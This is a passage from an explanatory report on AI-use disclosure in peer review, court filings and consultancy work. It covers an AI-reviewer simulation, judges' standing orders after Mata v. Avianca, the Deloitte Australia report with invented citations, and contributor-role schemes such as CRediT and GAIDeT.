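The researchers simulated how this half-point difference on a ten-point scale would affect acceptance. Their simulated conference accepted the 41 of 150 papers that a single AI reviewer rated highest, based on ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate of 27.4%. At first, every paper carried the statement that the authors had used no AI. The researchers then gave one accepted paper at a time the agent statement, replaced its rating with one for that version, and checked whether it would still be accepted.

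A paper can also lose its place because the same reviewer rates it differently the second time. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the exercise using each paper's second rating under the no-AI statement and subtracted the share of papers rejected that way.

When the models gave only a rating, the agent statement led Argon to reject an extra 16% of the accepted papers and Sonnet an extra 18%. When they wrote a review first, these increases fell to 8% and 10%, and Sonnet's was no longer statistically significant. Jev rejected an extra 13%.

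Jev's result depended heavily on how the conference used its output. In an invented example, Jev gives a paper a 60% chance of deserving an 8 and a 40% chance of deserving a 6, so its most likely rating is 8 and its average is 7.2. If the agent statement changes the chances to 55% and 45%, the most likely rating is still 8, but the average drops to 7.1, which could put the paper below dozens of others in a close competition. When the researchers ranked papers by Jev's average instead of its most likely rating, the agent statement led to the rejection of an extra 77% of accepted papers.

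The simulation describes one honest author among 149 who deny using AI. If every paper carried the agent statement and lost the same amount, the ranking wouldn't change. Real conferences also use several reviewers and a person who weighs their reports.

Authors can avoid the penalty without lying outright. Most of the real statements present AI as an assistant, even when it helped to run experiments, and Leysen and colleagues point out that such wording could describe almost any share of the work. Their statement about research help drew no penalty, while the one about an agent sometimes did. The safest wording for an author therefore gives reviewers less information about what to check.

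### Hiding the statement from the reviewer

Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences could still require an AI-use statement but hide it from an AI reviewer that rates the paper. They compare the statement to an author's name, which many conferences hide so it can't influence reviewers. They also ask whether a paper should get a lower rating because a master's student, rather than the professor in charge, collected the data.

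A statement of who or what did the work probably shouldn't affect a paper's score directly, but it can help a reviewer decide where to look. A reviewer with only an hour, for example, might sensibly check a student's data first. Hiding the statement completely would prevent reviewers from penalizing the paper for it, but would also remove this help.

A conference could keep both benefits by having one reviewer, human or AI, rate the paper without seeing the AI-use statement, while another uses the statement to choose which code, data or references to check. Alternatively, reviewers could submit a provisional rating, then read the statement and have to explain any change to the rating. Nobody seems to have tested either arrangement.

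If AI reviewers can check every paper, a declaration that helps conferences choose which papers to check becomes less important. Leysen and colleagues paid an average of 5.8 cents for each quick review in their experiment, but they would like AI reviewers to focus on checking claims, reproducing results and finding mistakes in references, which would cost much more. While thorough checks remain scarce, conferences still have to decide which papers get them.

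The study doesn't show whether AI reviewers would respond to a disclosure by checking more if they could. They received only the paper and a form to fill in, with no code or data.

### Telling experts how an abstract was written

Disclosure may sometimes raise ratings. In the abstract-reading experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, about half of the machine-learning experts learned whether each abstract was human-written, AI-edited or AI-generated, and the others had to guess. These were the two groups' average trust scores, on a scale from −2 to 2:

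| How the abstract was written | Readers who guessed | Readers who were told |
|---|---|---|
| By a human | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| By a human, then edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| By AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Readers who knew the source gave human-written and AI-edited abstracts higher scores than readers who had to guess did, but scored AI-generated ones barely higher. When they later saw all three versions of the same abstract, 55% of those who knew the source preferred the AI-edited one, while those who had to guess showed no clear preference. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that openness about AI may affect trust more than AI involvement itself.

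That conclusion goes further than the data. The researchers tested each score against neutral but did not test the two groups against each other, and each group had only about 35 people. The guessing group was also an unusual comparison, because the survey asked those readers how likely it was that AI had been involved, and they suspected it even in the human-written abstracts. Knowing the truth may have raised trust mainly by removing that suspicion. In most experiments that found a penalty, readers who received no disclosure had no particular reason to think about AI.

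The readers' comments suggest that disclosure may help oversight. Readers who had to guess the source often looked for signs of AI in the style, while those who knew it wrote more about missing numbers and unsupported results. Reviewers who don't have to guess may have more attention left for the research. But the extra trust could also lead people to check less, and the experiment can't show which effect is stronger because the researchers didn't plant errors for readers to find.

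### The missing trial with human reviewers

Leysen and colleagues knew of no experiment that varied only the AI-use statement and measured how human reviewers rated the paper, and none seems to have appeared since.

For *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), Hazra, Majumder and colleagues paid 297 people to edit abstracts for an imaginary conference and recruited 159 others to review the results. Reviewers were about equally likely to accept an abstract whether AI or a human had written the original version, but they weren't told which, so the study didn't test the effect of disclosure.

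Only some of the people editing the abstracts knew whether a human or AI had written them. Those who didn't know made more changes to the human-written abstracts than to the AI-generated ones, which they found more readable. Those who knew changed both by similar amounts, mainly because they edited the human-written ones less. Knowing that AI had written an abstract therefore did little to make people revise it more heavily.

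Records from real peer review can't separate the effect of a declaration from the quality of the paper. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) used a detector, not authors' declarations, to identify AI-assisted papers at ICLR. These papers received lower ratings overall, but not among accepted papers. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) found that authors at JAMA Network journals declared AI use more often for manuscripts that were rejected or withdrawn before review than for those that were accepted or sent back for revision. In both cases, those judging the papers may have disliked the AI-written text, or authors with weak papers may have used AI more.

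A conference could settle the question by copying the trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The conference's software could remove the AI-use section from the copies sent to half of each paper's reviewers. John and colleagues calculated that 296 manuscripts would almost certainly be enough to detect a difference of 0.4 points on their five-point scale, and a large AI conference reviews many times that number. To study oversight as well as ratings, the conference would also need to record what reviewers checked and which errors they found.

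### Instructions for authors but not for reviewers

If reviewers have no guidance on how to interpret AI disclosures, a trial with human reviewers might find no more than the conflict-of-interest trial did. Li (2026), in *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, examined 15 public policy documents from ten organisations, including publishers such as Elsevier and Springer Nature and conferences such as NeurIPS. Nine of the organisations require authors to disclose AI use, and the tenth bans AI-generated text. Most specify where the disclosure should go and how much AI use triggers it, but none tells reviewers how to interpret it.

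Of the organisations Li studied, only Wiley states that using AI to prepare a manuscript is "not grounds for rejection". The statement is in its guidelines for authors, which reviewers may never read. Wiley also asks authors to disclose AI use in the cover letter, so only editors see the disclosure. None of the organisations has a specific procedure for authors who think a disclosure led to an unfair review. Li looked only at public documents, so some organisations may give reviewers private instructions.

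ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide told reviewers to notify the person overseeing the reviews if they suspected that an author had hidden AI use, but it gave no instructions for when an author had disclosed it. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* covers only the reviewers' own use of AI. Reviewers who use it to write or edit a review must submit their original assessment and their exchanges with the model. Senior organisers can then compare the original assessment with the final review, but reviewers have no similar way to check an author's statement.

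Authors must guess how reviewers will react to a declaration of AI use. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, writes that authors may fear a lower score if they disclose AI use in a polished manuscript. They may also fear that a journal will ask why they didn't use AI if their English is awkward. Reviewers may be just as unsure how to treat a declaration. Li cites an experiment in which disclosing AI help with writing lowered average ratings and made evaluators disagree more.

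Li recommends telling reviewers not to penalise disclosed AI use and to treat disclosure as evidence of the author's integrity. Removing the penalty would help honest authors but wouldn't by itself help anyone find errors. Treating disclosure as evidence of integrity could lead reviewers to trust a paper too much, since an author can be honest about using AI and still have failed to check its output.

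Li also recommends that reviewers lower a score only for a specific concern about the work itself, which would be more useful for oversight. A reviewer who distrusts AI-generated data would then have to look for a problem with the data. Journals could add instructions for particular uses. If AI found the literature, for example, the reviewer could open five of the references and check that they support the claims. If AI generated the data, the reviewer could ask how the authors validated it. If AI only corrected the grammar, the reviewer could ignore the statement.

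## Court filings and a consultancy report

Opposing lawyers have strong reason to look for mistakes in a court filing, while journal reviewers have little to gain from finding them in a paper. A judge can also fine the person who made the mistake. Some judges have required AI disclosures since 2023, so courts should be a good place to see whether such rules work.

### From one bad filing to three kinds of rule

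The rules began with *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. When the airline asked the judge to dismiss the claim, the claimant's lawyers replied with a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Grossman, Grimm and Brown report in *Is disclosure and certification of the use of generative AI really necessary?* (2023) that the judge identified six of these. After the New York Times reported on the case in May 2023, several judges issued standing orders, a judge's own rules for the cases they hear.

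Some judges wanted to know about any use of AI. Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, ordered parties who used generative AI for research or drafting to "disclose in the filing that AI was used", according to Legal Dive. They also had to name the tool and explain how they had used it.

Other courts wanted lawyers to file a certification. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas ordered one in May 2023, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Texas, later proposed its own. Under that proposal, which The Texas Lawbook reproduces, lawyers would have certified either that they had not used generative AI or that all generated text "has been reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human".

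In 2024 the Fifth Circuit decided against any new rule. Its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* reminds lawyers that they must already check their filings and adds, "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense."

Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings* explains that a lawyer who signs a federal court filing already certifies, under Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules, that its statements of fact and law have support. That rule applied to the lawyers in *Mata* and did not stop them. Supporters of special orders can cite this as proof that the old duty isn't enough, and opponents can reply that lawyers who ignored one certification might well ignore another.

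### The argument over special orders

Grossman and colleagues objected that judges' orders differed in scope and were often too broad. Some applied to AI in general, which arguably includes ordinary search tools. They worried that the orders would confuse lawyers and discourage people who can't afford a lawyer from using AI to prepare their own cases. They preferred a public notice about the risks, or consistent rules for a whole court, adopted after public comment. Grimm, a retired federal judge, later called the Fifth Circuit's decision a "wise choice", according to Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*.

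Judge Kang, who supports the orders, told Law360 in *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* that lawyers caught citing invented cases keep saying they didn't know AI could produce them. Kang's order is meant to educate lawyers and people representing themselves, and to promote public trust in the courts. The educational argument was probably strongest in 2023. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (AFP, 2026) reports that by June 2026 one judge had fined a lawyer $1,000 and written that ignorance of the risks was no longer an excuse. But people who represent themselves may never see such rulings, and an order that reaches them before they file could still teach them about the risks.

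Neither argument depends on judges reading disclosures and checking more. Canada's Federal Court, however, adopted its rule partly for that purpose.

### Two declarations

Since December 2023, the Federal Court has required anyone who uses AI to generate content for a filing to declare it in the first paragraph. Pharma in Brief's *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings* (2024) gives the suggested wording as "Artificial intelligence (AI) was used to generate content in this document". The notice applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves.

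Justice Alan Diner, who chaired the court's technology committee, said that a declaration puts the court and the other side on notice, so judges, their clerks and opposing lawyers can look into the filing. Diner hoped the opposing lawyers would do most of the checking.

Schmitz reported in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure* (2024) that the Federal Court had received only two declarations of AI use by November 2024, one in English and one in French. The court expected about 24,000 applications for judicial review that year. If only 1% of them involved AI-generated text, about 240 should have included a declaration, and roughly one in a hundred of those did.

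To reassure people, the court promised in May 2024 that a declaration would not, by itself, make judges think worse of a filing. Evidently few declarations followed, though it's hard to say why. Some people may not have known about the rule. Others may have doubted the promise, which couldn't bind the opposing lawyers, or worried about what their clients would think.

The court's guidance could also cause confusion. Diner said lawyers must declare AI use if they asked AI for the leading cases on a topic, even if they then confirmed that every case was real. But they didn't have to declare grammar checkers or legal research software. Many research products now contain language models that search a database before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in such products.

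In *Hussein*, a 2025 immigration case, a lawyer relied on one such product, Visto.ai, a research tool for Canadian immigration lawyers, without verifying its citations. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and disclose AI use requirements from the Federal Court*, the judge could not find several of the cited decisions and repeatedly ordered copies, but the lawyer admitted this only after the last order. Schofield (2025) reported in *Federal Court judge strikes SRL's submission in employment dispute* that, in another case that year, the court removed a filing by a man representing himself and ordered him to pay $500. He had cited an invented decision and had not declared using AI.

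In *Hussein*, the declaration arrived only after the judge had discovered the problem, so it didn't help the judge decide what to check. Enforcement that starts from a visible error also does little to encourage people to declare AI use when their filings look correct. They can stay silent at almost no risk, even if a real case they cite doesn't support their argument.

### Counting invented citations

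The best-known record of the problem is a public database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. The totals come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and Vaquill AI (2026):

| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
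|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 were in the United States. The total kept rising after June 2026, but no faster than before. That could mean the problem has stopped getting worse, or that courts issued fewer decisions over the summer. The figures also depend on when Charlotin finds and adds a case, which may be months after someone filed the document.

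Charlotin explains that the *AI Hallucination Cases* database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out mere allegations and can't include invented citations that nobody noticed. It also doesn't count filings without invented citations, so it can't show whether a rise in cases comes from a higher error rate or from more people using AI.

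Courts may also have become better at spotting these errors. eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains the increase, because better detection should also have uncovered many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But courts have little reason to check the citations in cases they have already decided. An invented case that a judge missed in 2023 will probably stay undiscovered, so the old totals are a poor guide to how common the problem was.

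Most of the recorded cases don't seem to have begun with an honest disclosure of AI use. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* examined 342 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 and found that the court had inferred the use of AI in most of them. This doesn't prove that disclosure fails, because a lawyer who disclosed AI use and cited only real cases would have no reason to appear in the database.

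It's also unclear whether invented citations became rarer where orders applied. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that the current mix of orders has done little to stop them and calls for a nationwide rule that would be a stronger deterrent. Martinson's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* (2025) reported that more judges were adopting orders while lawyers continued to get into trouble. These accounts make it unlikely that the orders have solved the problem, but there might have been more invented citations without the orders.

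A comparison based on court decisions could make a successful order look harmful. If an order prompts judges to examine citations more closely, they will catch more invented ones, and the database will grow. Researchers would do better to take filings from before and after a court adopts a rule, along with filings from a similar court without one, and run every citation through a checking program. This would include the invented cases that judges missed. Charlotin offers such a program, with paid plans, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, although anyone can download the database and inspect it.

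### The rules in late 2026

The United States still has no national rule on AI in court filings. The Northern District of Texas, where Starr issued the 2023 certification order, now requires lawyers to disclose generative AI use on the first page of a brief, under its own heading, and lets judges order them to identify the parts AI prepared (Yeary, 2026). Identifying those parts could be more useful to someone checking the brief than the first-page disclosure, but it is required only if a judge orders it. Judge Kang's order emphasises competent use of AI but does not require certification that a human proofread the document.

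Florida's Supreme Court took a different approach in 2026. Lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that the legal authorities in their state court filings "exist and are accurately cited", according to the National Law Review. Because the requirement concerns the accuracy of citations, nobody has to decide whether a research product counts as AI or whether rewriting a paragraph counts as generating it.

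Other courts combine disclosure with certification. Ropes & Gray describes a court rule that took effect in October 2025 and required parties to list any documents they had prepared with generative AI. Anyone who had used it also had to sign a certificate that they had reviewed the filing and verified its accuracy, or the court would strike the filing.

### The Deloitte report

A client who commissions a report has no opposing lawyer to check it. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, which automates penalties for people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025.

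Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. The first clue was a book the report attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. According to Paoli's *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (2025), Rudge had never heard of the book and thought its title sounded preposterous. He knew the field well enough to be suspicious without any disclosure of AI use.

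On 22 August, a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent Deloitte and the department a list of four doubtful works. Two books attributed to Crawford and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not exist. The fourth was a real article by Terry Carney, cited under the wrong title. The newspaper later found that the report also cited a non-existent work by Björn Regnell, a Swedish professor.

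The false quotation was in the report's summary of *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case about unlawful automated welfare debts. The report attributed two sentences about the burden of proof to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a ruling by "Justice Davis". The judge's name was Davies, the court's orders had no such paragraphs, and the quotation appeared nowhere in them. The report's citation for *Amato* belonged to an unrelated immigration case.

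Deloitte was slow to explain what had happened. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that the firm first planned to tell the press that a few titles "did not fully match the corresponding sources". In a letter that evening, Deloitte said that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Neither message mentioned AI. The journalist asked about the quotation five days later.

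On 2 September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance about two uses of AI. The employment department had agreed in advance that the firm could use a language model to analyse computer code. Near the end of the project, staff had also used AI to shorten the *Amato* summary and to "complete and format citations". Deloitte attributed the false references to the later use, and said its staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others.

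Deloitte also wrote that it had told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, denied this in a letter the department published, writing that nobody had told the department that AI was responsible. She demanded repayment of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, citing the quality of the report and Deloitte's admission that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

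The corrected report appeared on 3 October with a disclosure in its methodology section. Tadros and Karp reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (2025) that Rudge called this a confession and concluded that the recommendations could not be trusted because AI had done the core analysis. But Deloitte's covering letter shows that the disclosure was added to record code analysis the department had already approved. The firm attributed the false references to its work on citations and the court case, which the letter did not list among the AI uses newly disclosed in the report.

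The disclosure was therefore true, but a reader who used it to decide what to check would have started with the code analysis rather than the part of the work where Deloitte said AI had introduced the errors. The code analysis may still have been unsound, and Rudge fairly complained that the public should have known about it from the start.

### What an earlier disclosure might have changed

The department knew before accepting the report that AI had analysed the code. On 1 July, three days before the final version was due, its staff sent Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues", including footnote links to missing pages and web addresses containing spaces. The staff were checking the references, but apparently as a proofreader would. Broken links are common in human work too, and being told that AI had analysed the code gave the staff no particular reason to suspect that a cited book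 did not exist.

A general statement that "AI supported the preparation of this report" would probably have changed little, because the department had already accepted AI on the project and Deloitte would likely have added that staff reviewed its output. A statement that AI had completed some of the citations would at least have identified what to check. But even this might have sounded like a formatting task, which some disclosure rules exempt. Many authors would consider completing citations too minor to mention, but by Deloitte's account it led to the most embarrassing errors in the report.

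The department could have found the problem with little work, even without any disclosure. After the scandal, its staff went through the references and recorded whether they could find each source. Their list for the final report runs to footnote 141, and at least eight of those footnotes cited the invented works attributed to Crawford and Adams. Someone who looked up 20 footnotes at random would have had about a 72% chance of finding at least one of the eight. At five minutes each, checking 20 footnotes would take less than two hours, and checking all 141 would take about 12 hours.

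Looking up the sources would not have shown whether they supported the report's claims. In its corrections, Deloitte replaced an invented Crawford book, cited in six footnotes, with the same real chapter each time. It replaced an invented Adams article about lessons from social security with an article about the structure of Australia's information commissioner's office and a second work on regulation. If the firm could swap the sources within a day without changing its argument, the argument may never have depended on them.

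The journalist pointed out that Deloitte had cited the real Carney article for a recommendation about modular software, although the article argued against overly restrictive welfare conditions. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and "misguided". An official would have to read the article and understand the recommendation to judge who was right, and disclosing AI use would not have made this much easier.

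### New terms for consultants

Deloitte repaid the final instalment, about 22% of the contract. In October its chief executive apologised to the department in a letter, writing that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The partner responsible is leaving the firm, according to HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that by December the Department of Finance was also reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved supplier.

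The Department of Finance has changed the standard documents that federal agencies use to hire consultants, including those for the panel through which the department hired Deloitte. Agencies now choose whether to allow AI. If they do, the consultant must say which systems it will use, how, and how much. The contract then limits the consultant to approved systems and requires it to check their output and keep detailed records of its AI use. The email announcing these changes doesn't mention Deloitte, so the scandal may not have caused them.

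The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador changed its procurement rules after apparently AI-generated citations turned up in two government reports, one by Deloitte Canada. According to CKOM, bidders must now say whether they intend to use AI, and the province can audit that use. Canada's federal procurement department also requires suppliers to disclose AI use in advance. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, argues in Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors* that disclosure is not enough and governments need to be more closely involved.

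When consultants disclose AI use in advance, rather than in a note in the finished report, the client can still refuse it or demand particular checks. But they can only disclose in advance the uses they have planned. Deloitte asked permission for the large, planned use of AI but did not tell the department about the small tasks at the end, and a proposal written months earlier might not have included them either. The requirement to keep records may therefore do more good than the requirement to describe the plan, as long as somebody reads the records.

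### Informing the checker or binding the author

A disclosure helps only if the recipient does something useful with it, while a certification can help even if nobody reads it, because the author may do the check before signing. A certification also makes the author easier to punish, since falsely stating "I opened every source" is harder to excuse than failing to notice an error.

Certification should also reduce moral licensing, because an author who certifies that the sources are real can't reasonably leave that check to the reader. This is an argument rather than a finding, since the experiments on conflicted advisers tested disclosure, not certification. Signing might still make people feel so honest that they take less care with whatever the certificate doesn't cover.

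Whether the threat of punishment is enough depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filing has a 20% chance of containing a serious citation error and the other side has a 30% chance of noticing it. A $1,000 fine then has an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.3 × $1,000 = $60. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, that justifies a ten-minute search to confirm that the cases exist ($50), but not three hours of reading to confirm that they support the argument ($900). A lawyer who cared only about the fine would do that reading only if the fine were above $15,000.

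Most lawyers care about more than the fine. Charlotin told AFP that a lawyer caught this way loses credibility, though some still win their cases. But the example suggests that lawyers who skip even the ten-minute search may not realise how likely an error is. A certificate could help by reminding them just before they file, and Florida's wording suits that purpose. However, a promise to cite cases "accurately" may not cover reading them closely enough to notice that they don't support the argument.

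Certificates can also become a formality. Esquire Solutions reports that many American law firms now attach an AI certification to every relevant filing by default, because requirements vary widely between courts. This is sensible for a busy firm, but a certificate attached automatically doesn't show that anyone checked the filing. It could even weaken oversight if a judge's clerk sees it and decides not to look up the cited cases.

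The Deloitte affair shows that a general assurance may be worth little. On 22 August the firm stated in writing that the errors were limited to the footnotes and references, but this was false. On 27 August the department asked for a "personal assurance" that the firm would verify the final report. Deloitte then ran a review under its chief risk officer and confirmed that it had corrected the citations. Yet the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes that the report needed further corrections in February 2026. It doesn't describe them, and they may have been minor.

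A certificate would be easier to audit if it stated who checked each source, when, and what they checked it for. The client or the court could then pick a few entries at random and ask to see the evidence. Authors could also attach a copy of each cited decision from the start, with the relevant passage marked. In *Hussein*, the lawyer gave the explanation about AI after the judge asked for copies. Routinely requiring copies would take honest lawyers some time, but lawyers would have to find each case before citing it, and the other side could turn straight to the passage to see whether it supported the claim.

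## Contributor roles as a model for AI disclosure

Many journals already record who did what on a research paper, so asking who checked what would build on an existing habit. They use fixed lists of kinds of contribution, called contributor-role schemes. The most widely used is CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy. Its designers mainly wanted to share credit more fairly, but a reviewer might use a similar record of AI use to see which tasks AI did, who was responsible for them and what still needs checking.

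### From author lists to roles

The order of names on a paper means different things in different fields. In biomedical research, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually led the project, but some author lists are alphabetical or random. Eggleton and Keirs (2025) write in *Why it's important to know who did what in a research paper* that articles with thirty authors are now common. A reader who finds a problem in the statistics of such an article can't tell which of the thirty to ask.

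The list can also be wrong. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) describes "ghost" authors, who contribute substantially but get no credit, and "gift" authors, who get credit without really contributing.

The Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds health research, and Harvard University held a workshop on these problems in 2012, according to *Origins of CRediT* by the National Information Standards Organization (NISO). A group that included biomedical journal editors then developed a list of roles. In a 2013 survey, about 230 of 1,200 invited authors tried a draft of the list on their own recent papers. Of these, about 45% thought it was more accurate than how the journal had recorded their contributions, and 37% thought it was equally accurate. Journals have widely used the list, called CRediT, since 2015, and it became an American national standard,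 ANSI/NISO Z39.104-2022, in January 2022 (NISO, 2022).

The 14 roles fall roughly into three groups:

- **Planning and support:** conceptualization, methodology, funding acquisition, resources, supervision, project administration
- **Research:** investigation, data curation, software, formal analysis, validation, visualization
- **Writing:** original draft, review and editing

One person can have several roles, and several people can share the same role. Publishers can also ask whether each person's part was "lead", "equal" or "supporting", but NISO notes that this detail isn't currently part of the standard.

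A study cited in *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge et al., 2026) found CRediT roles in 848,841 papers from 2024, or 22.5% of those with full text in a large database. Some publishers require CRediT, including PLOS, which used a five-role list until 2016.

### How far to believe the roles

Maddi and Teixeira da Silva (2025) list their own CRediT roles in *Beyond authorship*, a study of contribution records. Maddi claims eleven roles, and Teixeira da Silva claims seven of those. A reader learns that only Maddi curated the data and ran the formal analysis, which is useful if the numbers look odd. But both claim "validation" and "supervision", and the reader can't tell what either of them validated or whom they supervised.

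Contributor roles add information to author order. The research group U-CHASS (2026) reports on an analysis that found large differences between disciplines and concluded that an author's position alone may misrepresent credit.

Checking whether the claims are true is harder. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) compared 1,274 contribution statements with clues in the papers' source files. Many scientists write in LaTeX, a typesetting system that lets authors define their own shortcuts, which can suggest who did the writing. About 88% of the people this method identified as writers had also declared that they wrote, but the method identified only 69% of those who had declared it. The others may have exaggerated or contributed in ways that left no shortcuts, such as emailing comments. The researchers used the statements to test their method, so the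 results show that the two sources mostly agree, but not which is right when they differ.

Authors have a reason to inflate their roles, because claiming another role looks good and has no downside. *Using the contributor role taxonomy (CRediT) as a tool* (Partin and Hosseini, 2025) cites a survey of 4,267 researchers in which 40% said they had experienced problems with others taking credit for their work. The survey covered credit in general, so it doesn't show how often people misuse CRediT.

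Authors have the opposite incentive for most of an AI disclosure. Readers may mark them down for using AI, so they gain by understating its role. They also gain by overstating how carefully they checked its output. A reviewer should therefore be most suspicious of a record that reports little AI use and very thorough checking, even though an honest and careful author would write the same thing.

### Settling disputes at the National Institutes of Health

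Disputes between authors are a tougher test of CRediT. Partin and Hosseini describe how the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, uses it when its own researchers disagree over who should be an author and in what order. The agency handles about a dozen new disputes a year. In roughly half, the researchers ask for help settling informally, and in the rest they seek a formal decision.

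In a formal case, a neutral fact-finder gives the people in dispute a spreadsheet with all 14 roles and their definitions. Each person fills in what every researcher did and adds notes. In a separate spreadsheet that lists every figure in the paper, they say who collected, analysed and interpreted the data behind each one. They may also have to give the dates they collected the data. The fact-finder can compare these answers with laboratory records, drafts and emails before a senior official makes a binding decision.

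Researchers settle about three-quarters of reported conflicts within a few months. Partin and Hosseini don't compare this with disputes handled without the spreadsheets, and they leave it to future research to test whether such tools make decisions more consistent. They also warn that CRediT can't show who contributed most. Its roles aren't ranked, and a person with five small roles may have done less than someone who spent a year collecting data.

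The spreadsheet of figures may be a better model for AI disclosure than CRediT. A claim to have done "investigation" is almost impossible to disprove, but a claim to have collected the data for a particular figure in March can be compared with a laboratory notebook. Unlike most peer reviewers, the fact-finder has the time and authority to ask for that notebook.

### What carries over to AI

A fixed list of tasks would help authors remember uses of AI they might otherwise leave out. Like the list ICLR now uses, it would also make an omission harder to excuse.

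If a paper named a person for each task, a reviewer would know whom to question. A general statement that all authors take responsibility doesn't identify anyone who can explain a particular result. Mirończuk argues that each author needs to be able to understand, justify and defend the claims in their own part of a paper, but not necessarily in the whole paper. That fits modern research, where the person who ran the statistics may know little about the chemistry.

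CRediT can also be machine-readable. In the format described in IOP Publishing's *CRediT*, each role has a standard name and identifier, so software can find everyone who held it. With similar records of AI use, an editor could search submissions for those in which AI had suggested references, or find every paper that relied on a model with a newly discovered fault. However, Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues report that many publishers collect CRediT roles only as text at the end of a manuscript and don't pass them on as structured data. Publishers could easily make the same mistake with AI disclosures.

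Other features of CRediT suit AI less well. Its "validation" role covers fact-checking, replication and similar work, but only identifies who did it. A statistician who re-ran every analysis and one who glanced at two tables could both claim the role, and a reader wouldn't know what either had checked or found.

An AI tool also can't be held responsible for errors. If authors listed ChatGPT as the contributor for "formal analysis", nobody would be responsible for the analysis. A record of AI use has to name both the tool that did the task and the person responsible for it.

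CRediT has also kept the same roles since 2015, while AI changes every few months. *The Contributor Role Taxonomy tool must serve to record extent of authorship* (2026), a letter to *Nature*, cites a 2025 article in the same journal in which people central to CRediT's development argued that its types of contribution need updating and extending. The letter asks for CRediT to record how much each person did as well. Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2025 article, agree that the roles need an update but say that the money and organisation for it are currently unavailable. They also doubt that one list could ever suit every discipline, and warn that adding many roles would make the list harder to use.

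### Schemes built for AI

*GAIDeT (Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy)*, by Suchikova, Tsybuliak and colleagues (2025), adapts contributor roles to AI and proposes a list of research and writing tasks that people delegate to it. According to Price's *GAIDeT* (2025), authors record which tasks they delegated, at which stage, how they used the output and which version of the tool they used. They can name the person responsible or declare that they all share responsibility. The *GAIDeT Declaration Generator*, an online form, turns the answers into a statement. The tasks have machine-readable identifiers, and Bioregistry's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Delegation Taxonomy* describes the scheme as an extension to CRediT.

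GAIDeT gives a reviewer more information than "We used ChatGPT", but it can be vague about how the AI's work was checked. In an example in Future Campus' *Research integrity demands an AI taxonomy*, the authors declare that they delegated tasks, including a literature search, "under full human oversight". This could mean that somebody opened every source, or that somebody read the AI's summary and found it plausible. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* objects more broadly to the GAIDeT designers' argument that researchers can use generative AI responsibly by being open about it.

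Kari Weaver's Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework (2024) also adapts contributor roles. Its 14 categories cover activities such as developing ideas, analysing data and writing. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, point out that the framework offers a structure for statements but that nobody had evaluated it as a tool. They condensed its categories into six for DAISY, an online form that generates a disclosure statement from an author's answers. Authors rate AI's contribution to each activity as none, low, medium or high, and can add notes. They can also enter the tools they used, the data they gave those tools, any safeguards, and how a person reviewed the output.

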